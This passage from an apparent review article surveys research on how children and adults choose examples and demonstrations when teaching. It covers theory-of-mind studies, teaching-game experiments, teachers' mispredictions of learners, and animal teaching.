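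In one task, a child sees a white fork and learns that it's a "dax" and that "dax" means fork. She has to teach this to an adult using only pictures of the white fork, a white spoon and a black fork. The white fork alone leaves three possibilities: "dax" could mean fork, white, or white fork. If she shows that the black fork is also a dax, only "fork" remains. When the word means "white fork", she has to show that neither the black fork nor the white spoon is a dax. A second task used toys, some of which worked when someone operated one part and others only when someone operated two together. If the child's examples left more than one possibility open, the adult listed those possibilities aloud and asked her to teach more. Children who needed fewer of these prompts scored better.

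The study included 61 preschoolers with an average age of just under four. Bass and colleagues first measured their theory of mind with standard false-belief tasks. For example, Sally puts a cookie in a box and leaves, Anne moves it to a bag, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Forty children did poorly on these tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 22 of them to practise the two teaching tasks twice a week for six weeks and 18 to a control group, then tested the children's understanding of false beliefs again.

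Children with better theory of mind chose better evidence, even after Bass and colleagues controlled for age and for whether the child understood that spreading out a row of objects doesn't change how many there are. Children whose understanding of false beliefs improved more over the six weeks also did better on the teaching tasks. Bass and colleagues also found tentative evidence that the teaching practice itself improved theory of mind.

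The first two findings are correlations. They fit the idea that children use theory of mind to choose evidence, but a third ability could explain why the two are related. A child with better language or a better memory might find it easier to follow the story about Sally and to keep track of three possible meanings of "dax". Controlling for age and number doesn't rule this out.

Random assignment does deal with that problem, but only for the question of whether practice at teaching improves theory of mind. The inferential social learning account depends on the reverse, that better theory of mind improves teaching. To test that, researchers would have to train children to understand beliefs and then see whether they chose better examples. During the practice sessions, children also heard an adult describe what somebody else was thinking, as in "it could be the bell, or it could be the wheel",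 and six weeks of this might improve a child's theory of mind even if she never taught anybody.

### Teaching and showing off

The utility rule leaves out children's concern for how the lesson makes them look. *Look, I can do it!* (Asaba and Gweon, 2018), from the Stanford Social Learning Lab, reported that young children give up opportunities to teach others so that they can demonstrate their own competence.

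Kane describes another experiment on this motive, in which a child tried to make a red toy play music while a researcher called Anne watched. The toy was rigged to fail twice and then work. Anne left after the two failures for some children and stayed to see the success for others. Each child then got the same results with a green toy while Anne was out of the room. When the experimenter asked which toy they would like to show Anne on her return, children were more likely to pick the red one if she had not seen it work.

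These children chose evidence for its effect on Anne's beliefs, as a good teacher would. They knew which false impression she had and which demonstration would correct it. But they wanted to change what she believed about them, and the best toy for that may not be the one she would gain most from learning about.

Wanting to help and wanting to show off can also lead to the same choice. A child who teaches a friend the harder of two toys saves the friend the most effort and shows that she has mastered it. Showing off is a less likely reason to press 17 buttons that do nothing, especially when the child presses them for the one learner who would otherwise think they all worked.

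## Experiments on how adults choose examples and demonstrations

The children who taught Elmo were in effect choosing between a short lesson and a complete one. A closer test of the teaching equations requires a task with many truthful examples, only a few of which are good for teaching. Shafto and colleagues designed three such tasks for university students and called them teaching games, although the teachers and learners never met.

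### Marking out a rectangle

In the rectangle game, the teacher sees a rectangle drawn on a square board on a computer screen. The teacher clicks on two points, and the computer marks each one with a green circle if it's inside the rectangle or a red X if it's outside. The learner sees the board and the marks but not the rectangle, and uses the mouse to draw their guess.

The model predicts that a teacher who uses two green circles will put them in opposite corners of the rectangle, and that she will put any red X just outside its edge. A teacher who clicked at random would spread her marks evenly over the board. Corners help because they rule out more rectangles. Suppose the board is six squares by six, and the rectangle is four squares wide, three high, and one square in from the top and left edges. Green circles in two opposite corners leave only 15 of the model's 196 possible rectangles,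 while two neighbouring circles in the middle leave 80. A learner who expects a teacher to use corners can then pick the smallest of the 15.

Eighteen students acted as teachers and marked two points for each of 30 rectangles. After the researchers adjusted for area, the corners held 87% of the green circles, compared with the 50% expected from random clicking. The band nearest the rectangle held 97% of the red Xs, compared with an expected third. The fit is very good, but the analysis counted a circle in any corner as a success, so it didn't check whether the two circles were in *opposite* corners.

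Other students played only the learner. Those who believed that a teacher had chosen two green circles drew rectangles with the circles near the corners, but students who had picked the two points themselves, without knowing where the rectangle was, did not. The model predicted learners' guesses less accurately when they saw one green circle and one red X. Students who had just played the teacher tended to put the green circle in a corner, as the model predicted, but those who hadn't taught tended not to. Teaching first may have helped students see why a teacher would choose a particular point.

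Examples close to a category boundary are useful only if the learner can tell which side of it they are on. In an older study by Avrahami and colleagues, people taught categories of semicircles that differed in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside them. Neighbouring semicircles were hard to tell apart, and people preferred to teach with examples far from the boundary. When Shafto and colleagues added blurred perception to their model of the learner, it predicted the same preference.

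### Typical lengths and extreme ones

Many categories, unlike a rectangle with its sharp edges, have typical and unusual members. The researchers printed 27 cards for the second game, each with a line between 8 and 22 millimetres long. Most of the lines were close to the average of 14.5 millimetres. The researchers asked 28 students to choose three cards that would teach somebody how the lengths varied.

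Most of the lines were medium, so cards picked at random would mostly show medium lines. The model predicts a set of one short, one medium and one long line, which shows the learner both the typical length and the range. Nearly half of the students chose such a set, compared with the 18% expected from drawing three cards at random. The model fitted the students' choices significantly better than random sampling did, but less closely than in the rectangle game, since more than half of the students chose other sets.

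The learner's half of this game was the better experiment. Eighty-four people saw three cards and then rated how likely other lines were to belong to the same category. Some saw cards that a teacher had chosen and others saw random ones. Regardless of which cards they saw, half were told that a teacher had chosen them and half that they were a random sample. People who thought a teacher had chosen the cards were less willing to accept lines outside the range they had seen. That makes sense, because a teacher would have included the extremes, whereas a random sample could easily miss them. Since both groups saw the same kinds of cards, the difference must come from what they believed about how the cards were chosen.

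### What causes what

The third game used three features with made-up names such as "ziffing", joined by arrows. Turning on a feature usually turned on the features its arrows pointed to, and features sometimes came on by themselves. Thirty students saw the arrows and chose two features to turn on, or one to turn on twice, for a learner who couldn't see the arrows. A teacher choosing at random would be equally likely to choose any pair.

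| How the features are connected | Pair the model favours most | Correlation between the model and students' choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 each turn on 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.96 |
| 1 turns on 2, and 2 turns on 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.94 |
| 1 turns on both 2 and 3 | 1 twice | 0.97 |

The repeated action in the last row can inform the learner, even though it seems wasteful. When feature 1 comes on and the others follow, the learner can't tell whether 1 turned on both of them directly or started a chain in which 2 turned on 3. A teacher with a chain to teach would have turned on feature 2 next, to show that 3 follows from it, so by repeating feature 1 she implies that there is no chain. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the pair of actions favoured the explanation without a chain. They did so more than learners who thought the person was still working out the connections, although for one of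 the two groups told about a teacher this difference fell just short of significance.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because each set of arrows had only six possible pairs, and a teacher could find the favourite in every row without considering the learner. The teacher would only need to turn on each feature that had an arrow leading out of it or, if there was only one such feature, turn it on twice.

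### Teaching a pattern with one necklace

In these games the teacher shows part of what she wants to teach, such as a point in a rectangle or one line from a category. Teachers also often show a whole when they want the learner to learn only a part of it. For example, a knitter who points to the collar of a sweater may want a beginner to learn the rib stitch, which will also be useful for socks and hats. The beginner has to work out which part of the sweater the knitter wants to teach.

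In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 adults to play master artisans who visited 18 villages. Each village liked three motifs, patterns of two or three beads, and bought only necklaces that contained all three. For each village, the artisan made one necklace of ten orange and green beads, and an apprentice would have to work out the motifs from it. The artisan earned a bigger bonus if the apprentices did better.

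Write 0 for one colour and 1 for the other, and suppose that a village likes 000, 11 and 001. Both of these necklaces would sell there:

| Necklace | Other motifs it contains | Wrong sets of three motifs that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| 0000000111 | 00, 01, 011, 111 | 13 |
| 0001100011 | 00, 01, 10, 011, 100, 110 | 46 |

The first necklace changes colour only once, so it contains fewer different patterns and gives the apprentice fewer ways to go wrong. The teaching model favours it for that reason, although its equations have no term for simplicity.

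Ham and colleagues measured each necklace's complexity by estimating the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. The model's necklaces were simpler than necklaces picked at random from all those that contained the three motifs, and people's necklaces were simpler than the model's. The model also fitted people's choices much better than random sampling did.

Another 295 adults then played the apprentice. Each saw a mix of necklaces made by people, generated by the model, and generated at random, without knowing which was which. They learned more from simpler necklaces. They identified the most motifs from the human-made necklaces, fewer from the model's, and the fewest from the random ones. When they had to make new necklaces for the village, the human-made examples again helped most, but the model's were no better than random ones.

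Even so, people identified only about one motif in three. An ideal learner who assumed that the necklaces were random would have done little better, averaging 1.17 motifs to people's 0.99. Some apprentices may also have been careless, since in 30% of rounds they reported motifs that didn't fit the necklace in front of them.

### What the human teachers added

People's necklaces were simpler than the teaching model's, perhaps just because people liked simple necklaces or found them easier to make. Ham and colleagues tested a model of a teacher who prefers simple necklaces and doesn't think about the learner, and it fitted people's choices worse than the teaching model did. Adding a preference for simplicity to the teaching model didn't fully explain why people's necklaces were simpler.

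The order of the motifs is a better explanation. To teach 00, 100 and 101, people tended to make 0010010100, while the model was more likely to choose 1000000101. The human necklace reads from left to right as 00, 100, 101, with two beads left over at the end. In the model's necklace, 100 comes first and 101 comes last, and the beads between them are all the same colour. The learner in the standard model considers every way of dividing up a necklace, without favouring those that start at the left. The model fitted people's choices best when Ham and colleagues added a bias towards necklaces whose motifs follow one another from the first bead. The bias without the model fitted less well.

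Ham and colleagues take this to mean that teachers expected apprentices to read the necklaces like a line of text. If so, people's model of the learner was better than the one in the equations, which would explain why their examples worked better. But the artisans also made their necklaces from left to right, adding one bead at a time to an empty string. The easiest way to include three motifs is to enter them one after another and then fill the remaining space, regardless of who will read the necklace. No apprentice saw necklaces from the model with the left-to-right bias, so the experiment didn't test whether the order itself helped people learn.

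### Doing something and showing how

Teachers often demonstrate actions that also have an ordinary purpose. Someone cooking chicken for dinner will wash her hands after touching the raw meat, but someone teaching a beginner may make a point of washing them thoroughly where the beginner can see. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) applied the teacher's equation to such demonstrations, replacing the examples with routes across a grid. In the model, the demonstrator chooses a route based on what an observer would conclude if he assumed she was only trying to reach her goal efficiently.

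A grid three squares wide and two high illustrates the idea. You start in the middle of the bottom row, and your goal is the top left corner, but an observer knows only that it's one of the two top corners. You could go up and then left, or left and then up. Both routes take two steps, so if you only wanted to reach the goal, either would do. But if you also wanted to show the observer which corner it is, you would go left first, because a first step up could lead to either corner.

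Because people make mistakes, a walker's route gives evidence about her goal even after she arrives. Suppose a walker takes a wrong step 10% of the time and otherwise chooses at random among the steps that bring her closer to her goal. If she goes up and then left, the odds are 18 to one that the left corner was her goal, since she might have been heading right and slipped. If she goes left and then up, the odds are about 40 to one, because she would have had to slip twice if she were heading right.

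Ho and colleagues tested this on a larger grid with three possible goals. They told every participant where the reward was. Some earned a bonus for reaching it, while others earned one based on how well a partner who would see their route did at the task. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people showing a partner the route took the clearer one an average of 1.8 times out of three, compared with 1.1 for people only doing the task. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but people showing a partner the route zigzagged more. Ho and colleagues suggest that they were trying to signal that they were heading straight for the goal, which is hard on a grid without diagonal moves.

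In a second experiment, 58 adults crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth ten points. Orange, purple and blue tiles could each be safe or make the player lose two points, and the participants knew which were which. Some participants were just doing the task. Others were demonstrating it to a partner who would have to apply what they saw to a new grid, so showing a route across this one wasn't enough. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while demonstrators wandered over several safe colours and went back and forth between them. On average, demonstrators returned to squares they had already visited 1.4 times, compared with 0.1 times for the others. An observer can infer from the extra steps that the colours are safe, because someone who knew that orange tiles lost them points wouldn't keep stepping on them.

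However, there was no penalty for the extra steps in a detour, and the two groups earned about the same number of points. People might be less generous with their demonstrations if extra steps were penalized.

### Taking risks to inform somebody

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) describes a later experiment that did penalize moves. The 80 adult players lost one point for every step and ten for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player over the next square. Strong jumpers worked three quarters of the time and weak ones a quarter of the time, and players knew which kind they had. About half of the players also had to show a partner which kind it was, and won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

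Suppose you can either jump over a red tile or take four extra steps around it, losing four points. If the jumpers are strong, the jump fails a quarter of the time and you lose 2.5 points on average, so jumping is better. With weak jumpers you lose 7.5 points on average, so walking is better. Trying the jump therefore shows an observer that you believe the jumpers are strong, even if you land on the red tile. An observer who only counted successes and failures would conclude the opposite from a failed jump, because failure is three times as likely with weak jumpers.

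This lets the experiment distinguish two kinds of teacher. A teacher who thinks her partner only counts outcomes will make extra jumps where it's safe, while one who expects her partner to think about why she jumped also has a reason to make risky jumps. People who were demonstrating made more jumps than those who were just playing, and the odds that any given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. Ho and colleagues found that the full model, in which the observer infers intentions, predicted this, while the version that only counted outcomes did not. This is some of the best evidence that adults design demonstrations for a learner who reasons about minds, because copying a successful player or repeating an action until it works wouldn't produce the same risky jumps.

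The demonstrations also helped observers. Those who watched people showing had about 1.5 times the odds of judging a coloured tile correctly as those who watched people doing. For the jumpers, the odds of a correct answer more than doubled.

Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to inform them made much less difference. It raised the odds of a correct judgment about the coloured tiles by 14% and had no detectable effect with the jumpers. Ho and colleagues point out that there were only two possible answers about the jumpers and that the demonstrations were often clear enough already, which may explain the lack of effect. Even so, most of the benefit here came from the demonstrator thinking about the observer, and observers gained little more by taking the demonstrator's intention to teach into account.

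### Adjusting to the learner

None of these teachers could see how the learner was doing. A teacher who is wrong about the learner may choose examples that would be excellent for someone else. Adults in *When teaching breaks down* gave high-quality examples but failed to address wrong ideas that beginners found plausible, and they were confident that they had taught well.

A teacher can use a learner's response to correct their guess about what she believes. Suppose you show a friend the three working buttons on Elmo's toy, and think she is equally likely to expect the other 17 to work or to do nothing. She then reaches for a fourth button. If she would do that 80% of the time when she expected the rest to work and 20% of the time when she didn't, you should now be 80% sure that she wrongly expects them to work, so it would be worth pressing some of the buttons that do nothing.

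In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching*, Chen, Palacci and colleagues (2024) built a model of teachers who have to find out what a learner already knows, and tested it in two online experiments with 312 adults. In the first experiment, teachers chose examples that took account of the learner's background knowledge and changed them in response to feedback. In the second, learners gave more feedback when the teacher's examples didn't match what they already knew.

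The second finding matters for the first because a teacher can interpret feedback better if she knows when learners tend to give it. If they mostly speak up when an example doesn't help, then a learner's silence is mild evidence that the example was good. That inference would be risky in a classroom, where a student may also keep quiet because she is bored or embarrassed.

A teacher who is unsure what a student knows can also ask. In *Ask or Tell*, Osborn Popp and Gureckis model the choice between asking a question and giving an instruction. A question takes time and doesn't directly teach the student anything, but the answer can make the next instruction more useful. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the answer could change what the teacher does.

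### Brain activity in teachers

A teacher can choose the same example by reasoning about the learner or out of habit. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs* (2023), Vélez, Chen and colleagues looked for signs of reasoning about the learner using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. They scanned 28 adults who were choosing examples to teach learners how to answer abstract multiple-choice questions. The model that best described the adults' choices picks evidence to maximize the learner's belief in the correct answer.

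Activity in some of the brain's "mentalizing" regions tracked how strongly the learner would believe that answer. Mentalizing regions respond when people think about what others are thinking. The main ones are the temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the head above the ears, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. In *Mentalizing regions represent distributed, continuous, and abstract dimensions of others' beliefs*, Koster-Hale, Richardson and colleagues (2017) had already linked patterns of activity in such regions to features of the beliefs people were thinking about.

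The result is evidence against the idea that teachers choose examples without considering the learner, because a teacher who chose by habit would have no obvious need to track the learner's belief. But the signal could reflect something else that varies with that belief, such as the teacher's confidence in the example, which is likely to be high when the example leaves the learner nearly certain. The signal's location in mentalizing regions doesn't rule this out, because those regions can also be active when people aren't thinking about minds.

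The scans also can't show that teachers used the signal to choose their examples. A teacher might use a simple rule to pick an example and then imagine how the learner will react, which could produce similar activity. To test this, researchers could use magnetic stimulation to briefly disrupt one of these regions and see whether people chose worse examples for a learner but still solved the same questions themselves.

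## Where teachers mispredict what learners will conclude

A teacher can follow a sensible rule for choosing lessons and still teach badly, because the rule relies on her prediction of what the learner will conclude. In the made-up example of the toy, a child who is teaching Elmo follows the rule but wrongly thinks he has seen similar toys before, so she presses only the three working buttons. She expects the lesson to be worth 8.9 points, but it is worth 0.4.

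That child is mistaken about what the learner already believes. Teachers can also be mistaken about which explanations a learner would consider, what the learner can perceive, or how much the learner can take in. More teaching makes up for some of these mistakes but not others. If a learner starts out favouring a wrong idea by ten to one, and each example favours the truth by three to one, three examples are enough to change the learner's mind. But if the wrong idea has never occurred to the teacher, the teacher's examples may fit it as well as they fit the truth, and then adding more of them won't help.

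### Explanations the teacher didn't think of

Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, asked 20 adults to teach people how a machine worked. Five blocks, A to E, could go on top of it, and it turned on whenever B and E were both there. The researchers told the teachers this rule and asked them for three to 20 examples that would teach it to someone who knew nothing about the machine. The teachers gave 8.2 examples on average and were confident that these would work, rating their confidence at 6.05 out of 7. (A journal version of the study followed in 2023.)

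Ten learners saw each teacher's examples and then predicted whether each of the 31 possible combinations of blocks would turn the machine on. Half of the 200 learners made at most one mistake. The other half got 70.6% right on average, which Aboody and colleagues interpret as partial learning because it is better than chance. But the machine stays off for 23 of the 31 combinations, so someone who answered "off" every time would have scored 74%.

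When the researchers asked how the machine worked, 104 learners gave the right rule. Another 42 realized that the machine needed certain blocks but named the wrong ones, and 45 gave the wrong kind of explanation, such as that the distance between the blocks mattered or that the blocks had to spell an English word.

Suppose a teacher shows that block B does nothing alone, that block E does nothing alone, and that the two together turn the machine on. Among rules about one or two particular blocks, only the right one fits these examples, which is that the machine needs both B and E. A teacher who assumes the learner considers only such rules will expect the learner to be certain. But the examples also fit the theory that the blocks must spell a word, since B and E spell "be", and the theory that any two or more blocks will work. A learner who still finds all three explanations equally likely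 is only a third sure of the right one. The teacher could rule out both wrong theories by also showing that C, A and B, which spell "cab", leave the machine off.

To check whether the teachers had chosen bad examples, Aboody and colleagues put the examples into the learner's equation and varied which rules a simulated learner considered. When it considered only single blocks and pairs, the examples from 15 of the 20 teachers led it to give the right rule a probability above 95%. The same 15 teachers succeeded when the researchers added longer rules that each used only "and" or only "or". When they added rules that mixed the two, such as "B with either E or C", only five teachers succeeded.

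A simulated learner that treated the examples as random did almost as well. With the simpler rules, it became 95% sure for 13 teachers instead of 15 and needed about one more example. Most of the information was therefore in the examples themselves, and reasoning about why the teacher had chosen them helped only a little.

The analysis suggests that the teachers chose good examples for a learner with few ideas about the machine. But it can't directly explain the mistakes about spelling and distance, because the simulated learner never considered those theories. To address those mistakes, a second experiment first taught another 200 people how two other machines worked, both of which depended only on which blocks were on top. These people then saw the same examples as the first group. They got 92% of the combinations right, compared with about 85% in the first experiment, and 75% of them explained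 the rule correctly, compared with 52%. The number who gave the wrong kind of explanation fell from 45 to 7, while the number who named the wrong blocks hardly changed, from 42 to 39. Practice with the other machines could have helped in several ways, but the drop was mainly in the mistakes it should have prevented.

It isn't clear whether the teachers failed to think of the spelling theory or thought of it and assumed nobody would believe it. They had heard the rule at the start, so they had no wrong guesses of their own to remember. Aboody and colleagues suggest that people who learned something recently might teach it better, because they can still recall what else they considered.

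### The curse of knowledge

Psychologists call the difficulty of setting aside what one knows the "curse of knowledge". *Measuring Beliefs in Centimeters*, by Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff, tested three-year-olds, five-year-olds and adults. Participants knew where an object was and had to judge where someone with a false belief would search for it. Knowing the real location biased their answers at every age. The object could be anywhere along a continuous space, so the researchers could measure errors in centimetres. An adult who easily passes a test with two hiding places, like the one about Sally's cookie, may still show this smaller bias.

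Simulations by Quillien and Taylor Davies (2026) offer a possible reason why people find other minds hard to represent. An agent with limited mental resources often did best by tracking only which facts another agent also knew, and not what that agent believed. A teacher who did this would know that the learner hadn't grasped the rule yet, but wouldn't know that the learner thought it was about spelling. The simulations weren't about teaching, so they don't show that this is why teachers overlook wrong ideas.

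### What the learner can see

A teacher who knows which ideas the learner is considering may still describe the world in terms the learner can't use. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, studied this with a game in which a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect objects. Circles gained points, squares lost points and triangles were worth nothing. The colour of a circle or square determined how many points it gained or lost. The learner saw the shapes and colours but not the points. The teacher saw the points, and after each round either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. Some teachers could also see the learner's screen.

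| Learners' average score | Teacher could see shapes and colours | Teacher could see only the points |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher sent chat messages | 100 | 59 |
| Teacher demonstrated | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the shapes didn't raise the average score. These teachers wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which was true but of little use once the objects changed. A demonstration avoids this problem because the learner sees the robot collecting circles, even if the teacher doesn't know they are circles.

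These teachers mostly lacked information about the learner's view rather than holding false beliefs about it. Everyone had practised with both displays, so they could have known that the learner saw something different. The experiment therefore measured the harm from not knowing what a learner perceives, but not how often teachers are wrong about it. A teacher with a false belief might do more harm, for example by confidently explaining a colour-coded map to a colour-blind student.

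*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared teaching by language with teaching by demonstration in an experiment with 208 pairs. The rules varied in complexity. A simple rule might make all the blue objects good, and a harder one might make only filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes good. Language conveyed the rules better than demonstration, and its advantage grew as the rules became more complex. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. For example, if the good objects a teacher collects are mostly triangles, the learner may conclude that being a triangle makes an object good.

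A second experiment, with 284 pairs, hid the objects' features from some teachers. Again, this made teaching by language much less effective but did not harm teaching by demonstration. Three quarters of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score. In the 2020 game, too, most teachers played well, even though their points didn't count and they could have collected a single object to show its value. These teachers did much less to help the learner than the people in Ho and colleagues' studies, who took detours and risky jumps to inform an observer.

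When the rule was harder, people who taught it by demonstration rated the game as easy, but their learners rated it as hard. Teachers and learners who used language agreed about how hard it was. A teacher who demonstrates may therefore struggle to tell from her own experience that the learner is confused.

### How much the learner can take in

*Does the public know what researchers know?* cites evidence that adults tend to underestimate children's abilities, and that they judge observable abilities, such as the words a child says, more accurately than hidden ones, such as memory span. Underestimating or overestimating learners can lead to bad lessons, because techniques that help beginners can harm learners who are more advanced.

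In 2026, Ham, Arumugam and colleagues, in *Rational Teachers Should ‘Lie’ to Bounded Students*, modelled what a teacher should do if a learner can revise her beliefs only so far. Physics students, for example, learn Newton's mechanics before they find out that it fails at very high speeds. The teacher in the model chooses how often to make each statement *d* when each hypothesis *h* is true, so as to minimize

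$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C(d,h)]+I(D;H)$$

The first term measures how bad the learner's mistakes are on average. The second, called mutual information, measures how much the teacher's statements reveal about which hypothesis is true. Ham and colleagues use it to represent the effort of revising beliefs. The weight λ (lambda) is higher for learners who can take in more.

Some mistakes cost more than others:

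$$C(d,h)=\sum_{h'}P_{\text{learner}}(h'\mid d)\,M(h,h')$$

where *M*(*h*, *h*′) is the cost of believing *h*′ when *h* is true.

Ham and colleagues give an example with three hypotheses about space. It may be flat, curve like the surface of a ball, or follow a general geometry that allows both of these and more. The teacher can say that the angles of a triangle add up to exactly 180 degrees, to more than 180, or to less. On a ball they add up to more, while the general geometry allows all three. Ham and colleagues assumed a penalty of 0.5 for wrongly believing that space is flat, and a penalty of 2 for believing anything else when it is flat.

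The next table gives the expected losses for a learner who starts with no preference between flat space and the general geometry, and who assumes that the teacher picks at random among true statements. If she hears "exactly 180", she assigns a probability of 75% to flat space and 25% to the general geometry.

| What is true | Teacher says exactly 180° | More than 180° | Less than 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
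| Space is flat | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Space curves like a ball | 0.88 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| General geometry | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1.33 |

Choosing the best statement for each geometry would lower the average cost to 0.33, but the learner would have to absorb more information. With these costs and natural logarithms, if λ is below about 2, the teacher does best to say "exactly 180" for every geometry, even a ball, where it's false. As λ rose in Ham and colleagues' simulations, the teacher first began to say "more than 180" for the two curved geometries, and eventually made only true statements.

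The teacher in the model makes a false statement only because the model changes two features of earlier teaching models. Those models penalize a statement by the negative logarithm of the learner's belief in the truth, so a statement that rules out the truth gets an infinite penalty, however useful the resulting mistake might be. The version based on optimal transport also fixes in advance how often the teacher makes each statement overall, so she can't say "exactly 180" every time. Ham and colleagues simulated all four combinations of the old and new features, and the teacher made false statements only when both features were new.

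### Whether the approximation is worth the lie

Ham and colleagues argue that such approximations are meant as a bridge between what the learner believes and the truth, not to mislead. Their example supports this idea less than it seems to. If space curves like a ball, a learner who hears nothing and stays evenly split between the three geometries has an expected loss of 0.83, slightly less than the 0.88 she has after hearing "exactly 180". The false statement therefore doesn't bring her closer to a useful belief. The model requires the teacher to say something, and the teacher chooses this sentence because it helps a great deal when space is flat.

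The approximation also depends on the learner's trust. If the teacher would make the same statement whatever the truth is, the statement contains no information about the truth, so in the model it takes no effort to absorb. A learner who knew the teacher's policy would ignore the statement, but one who takes it at face value goes from 33% to 75% sure that space is flat, which is a large change for someone who is assumed to be unable to revise her beliefs much.

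The teacher may need only a few extra words to avoid saying something false here. She could say that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees on a flat surface, which is always true, but the model doesn't include this option. The model also covers only one lesson, so it leaves out what happens if the learner discovers that the teacher said something false. The six- and seven-year-olds who gave a puppet about 3 points out of 20 for calling a toy rabbit a cow might have ignored what he taught next. Newton's mechanics may still be a good place to start, but a student can learn it as an approximation from the beginning. Ham and colleagues acknowledge that their results are only theoretical, and that researchers still need to test whether learners' limits lead real teachers to use approximations.

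### Finding out what the learner concluded

Teachers can misjudge what a learner thinks even when they can ask questions. Aboody and colleagues describe a study by Michelene Chi and colleagues in which college students tutored eighth graders about the circulatory system for one and a half to two hours. The tutors could ask anything, but they still overestimated how much their students knew and sometimes missed their misconceptions.

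A useful test question gets different answers from learners who have the right idea and learners who have a wrong one. Someone who believes the word theory will correctly say that B and E turn on the machine, but a teacher can expose the theory by asking about C, A and B instead. She has to suspect the word theory before she can think of that question, so it helps to ask learners to explain the machine in their own words. In Aboody and colleagues' study, the scores showed that something had gone wrong, and the learners' explanations showed what it was.

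A teacher can also watch the learner try, which helps if she understands what she sees. The chat teachers in Sumers and colleagues' game watched every round, but those who couldn't see the shapes had trouble telling why the learner chose one object over another, and the learner couldn't write back to explain. For situations like this, Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations and then correcting specific mistakes in words.

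Children learn to look for this kind of evidence. *The cultural evolution of teaching* describes three-year-olds who treat having taught someone as proof that the person learned, as in "I know that he learnt it because I taught him!" Four- and five-year-olds focus more on how well the learner plays.

Good performance can mislead adults too. People watching a machine learn a task seem to equate visible success with learning, according to *Grounding Insight* (2026), although a learner can succeed by accident. *Causal illusions in the classroom* reports six experiments on a similar mistake, in which people who saw many students succeed wrongly concluded that a teaching technique was effective. If 80% of students would pass with or without a technique, it doesn't raise the pass rate, but a teacher who uses it with everyone will still see four successes for every failure. To judge whether it works,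 she needs to know how similar students do without it.

Checking a learner's progress also helps a teacher decide when to stop. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) recommends that automated teachers base this decision on the learner's measured progress instead of their own predictions.

Learners can correct a teacher's wrong idea of what they know without being asked. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, people taught a computer learner a rule for sorting cards. When the learner detected that a person probably had the wrong idea of what it knew, it might say that the rule seemed to be about shape but could still be about fill. Such statements made people's examples significantly more informative, based on data from 30 participants. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026)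 found small benefits from similar statements with 101 people. A human learner can help in this way only if she knows that she is unsure, so someone who is certain that the blocks have to spell a word has no reason to speak up.

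## Whether teaching requires reasoning about the learner's mind

The teachers who overlooked the spelling theory had an incomplete learner model, but people can also teach without one. A coach who starts every beginner on the same drill is following a teaching heuristic, a simple rule for choosing what to teach without working out what the particular learner believes. If such rules often produce good lessons, a good lesson is weak evidence that the teacher reasoned about the learner's mind.

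### Animals that teach by rule

Biologists usually define teaching by its effect. In Tim Caro and Marc Hauser's 1992 definition, an animal teaches if it changes its behaviour only in front of a naive observer, gains nothing immediate from the change, and helps the observer learn more easily. Many psychologists instead require the teacher to intend that someone learns. As Eva Brandl, Ruth Mace and Cecilia Heyes explain in *The cultural evolution of teaching*, the two definitions mostly cover the same behaviour, but a lecturer whose students learn nothing has taught only in the psychologists' sense.

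An animal can meet the biologists' definition of teaching with very little thought. Discover Wildlife's *Can animals teach?* describes how adult pied babblers, a southern African bird, make a purring call when they feed their chicks. The chicks learn to associate the call with food, and after leaving the nest they approach any adult that purrs. The adult only needs to follow a rule like "purr when you bring food".

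Meerkats even adjust their teaching to the pupil. Milius reported in *Science News* that pups are poor foragers when they first join a hunting party and beg noisily. Adults mostly give young pups dead or disabled prey, and give older ones more live prey to practise on. Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe found that adults choose the prey based on the sound of the begging, which changes as pups grow. When the researchers played recordings of older pups to a group with young ones, the adults brought more live prey, even though the pups were no more skilled. Hoppitt and colleagues (2008) treat the research on meerkats, and on ants that lead nestmates to food, as the standard for judging other claims of animal teaching.

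Lomas, Psychogiou and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching*, argue that traditional explanations confuse the purpose of teaching, helping others learn, with how a teacher achieves it. Thornton, a co-author, made a similar complaint with Nichola Raihani in *The proximate-ultimate confusion in teaching and cooperation* (2015). Lomas and colleagues propose asking how flexible a teacher is, how sensitive it is to a pupil's needs, and which mechanisms could explain this.

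The animal evidence refutes the claim that all teaching requires theory of mind, but it doesn't show that people teach as meerkats do. Each species of animal teacher usually teaches a single behaviour, so a rule for teaching it can evolve, whereas a child may have to teach someone how a new toy works. The children who taught Elmo can't have had a rule specific to his toy, though they may have had a general one, such as showing more to newcomers.

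### Teaching as a cultural product

Brandl, Mace and Heyes think each child builds the ability to teach from more general abilities, by watching and taking part in the teaching around her. These include spotting mistakes, learning from rewards, executive function and theory of mind, and their relative importance varies between societies. On this view, children who never encountered teaching would teach as simply as other animals do, or not at all. Brandl, Mace and Heyes disagree with psychologists such as Sidney Strauss, who regard teaching as a natural human ability centred on theory of mind.

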